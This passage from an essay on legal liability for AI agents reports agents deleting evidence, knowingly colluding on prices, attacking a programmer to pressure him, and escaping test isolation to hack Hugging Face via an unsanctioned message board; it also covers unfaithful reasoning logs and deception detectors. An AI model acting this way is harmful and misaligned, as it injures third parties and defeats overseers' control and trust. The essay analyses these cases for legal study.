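Rivasseau's results suggest that developers can build agents that refuse an obviously criminal order, since four of the 16 models never deleted the evidence. The Halden post would be a similarly clear case for an agent that knew the drug had no approval. The email to B is harder, because an agent must recognise price-fixing when its user has asked only for profit. In the vending-machine games, Claude Opus 5 mistook an illegal deal for a lawful one, while Claude Fable 5 recognised collusion and went ahead anyway.

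O'Keefe and colleagues present their proposal as a complement to the liability of users and developers. That liability is necessary because B's customers can't get compensation from software, even if the software has a legal duty. If A's agent broke its duty, a court would still have to decide whether A, the developer or both should pay.

### Whether written reasoning proves knowledge

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives courts a written record of reasoning that they rarely have for human defendants. In Rivasseau's test, GPT-4.1 wrote that deleting the messages would "limit civil/criminal exposure". O'Keefe and colleagues compare such text to a person's written explanation of what they were doing and why.

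An agent's explanation of its actions may be incomplete. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A log that doesn't mention wrongdoing is therefore weak evidence that an agent had an innocent reason.

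An apparent confession is better evidence, though a defence lawyer could still challenge it. If a model writes that a plan is illegal, it has at least stated the relevant rule, but that sentence may not have influenced what it did next. A model told to play a ruthless corporate assistant may also write what such a character would say.

A court could avoid part of this problem by comparing what the agent received with what it wrote. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a possible rule that an AI system "knows" any information in its input. If the trading agent opened a register showing that Halden's drug had no approval and then announced one, the court would not need to rely on the agent's own account. But the rule could be unfair when the input is long, because the model may have overlooked one line among thousands, and its error would look like a lie in the log.

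A model's internal activity could also provide evidence of deception. In 2025 tests, Apollo trained a detector on Llama's internal activity, and it distinguished honest from deceptive answers well. The researchers still considered it too unreliable to be a robust defence against deception, so its results are far from proof in a criminal trial.

### No prosecution so far

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over a message that an AI agent sent unprompted, and no court appears to have ruled on a price proposal or market post that an agent sent unprompted. The closest incident Krook describes is from February 2026, when an agent published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer called the attack an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

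A defamation case against OpenAI shows how a court might treat a developer. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. Ayres and Balkin, who cite the lawsuit, argue that developers should be liable for such statements if they designed or trained the model negligently. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had also warned users about errors, and the journalist had asked ChatGPT the question, whereas investors who read an agent's false post have neither asked for it nor been warned that it may be wrong.

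### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026 as California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the bill's supporters, and the technology group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

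California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls this ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, including intent in a fraud case. As a state law, AB 316 also can't change what a plaintiff has to prove under the federal Sherman Act or Rule 10b-5.

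Its effect on the email to B is uncertain. A could not defend itself by saying that its agent acted on its own, but it might argue that it made no agreement because no person at A agreed. The customers would reply that this is the same excuse in other words. A court would have to decide whether A was raising a forbidden defence or denying part of the customers' case.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could clarify what counts as foreseeable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to the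 Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

A company's liability may depend largely on how precisely it must foresee the harm. Few people would have predicted an attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents trying to find out how they were being scored, but it is much easier to predict that agents with hacking skills might get out of a test. A court could likewise ask whether A should have foreseen this email to B, or only that an agent told to raise profits might contact a competitor.

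The case may still not settle how responsibility is divided between developers and their customers. OpenAI both built the agents and ran the test, whereas A probably rented its agent from a developer that knew nothing about A's prices, its rivals or the instruction to raise profits.
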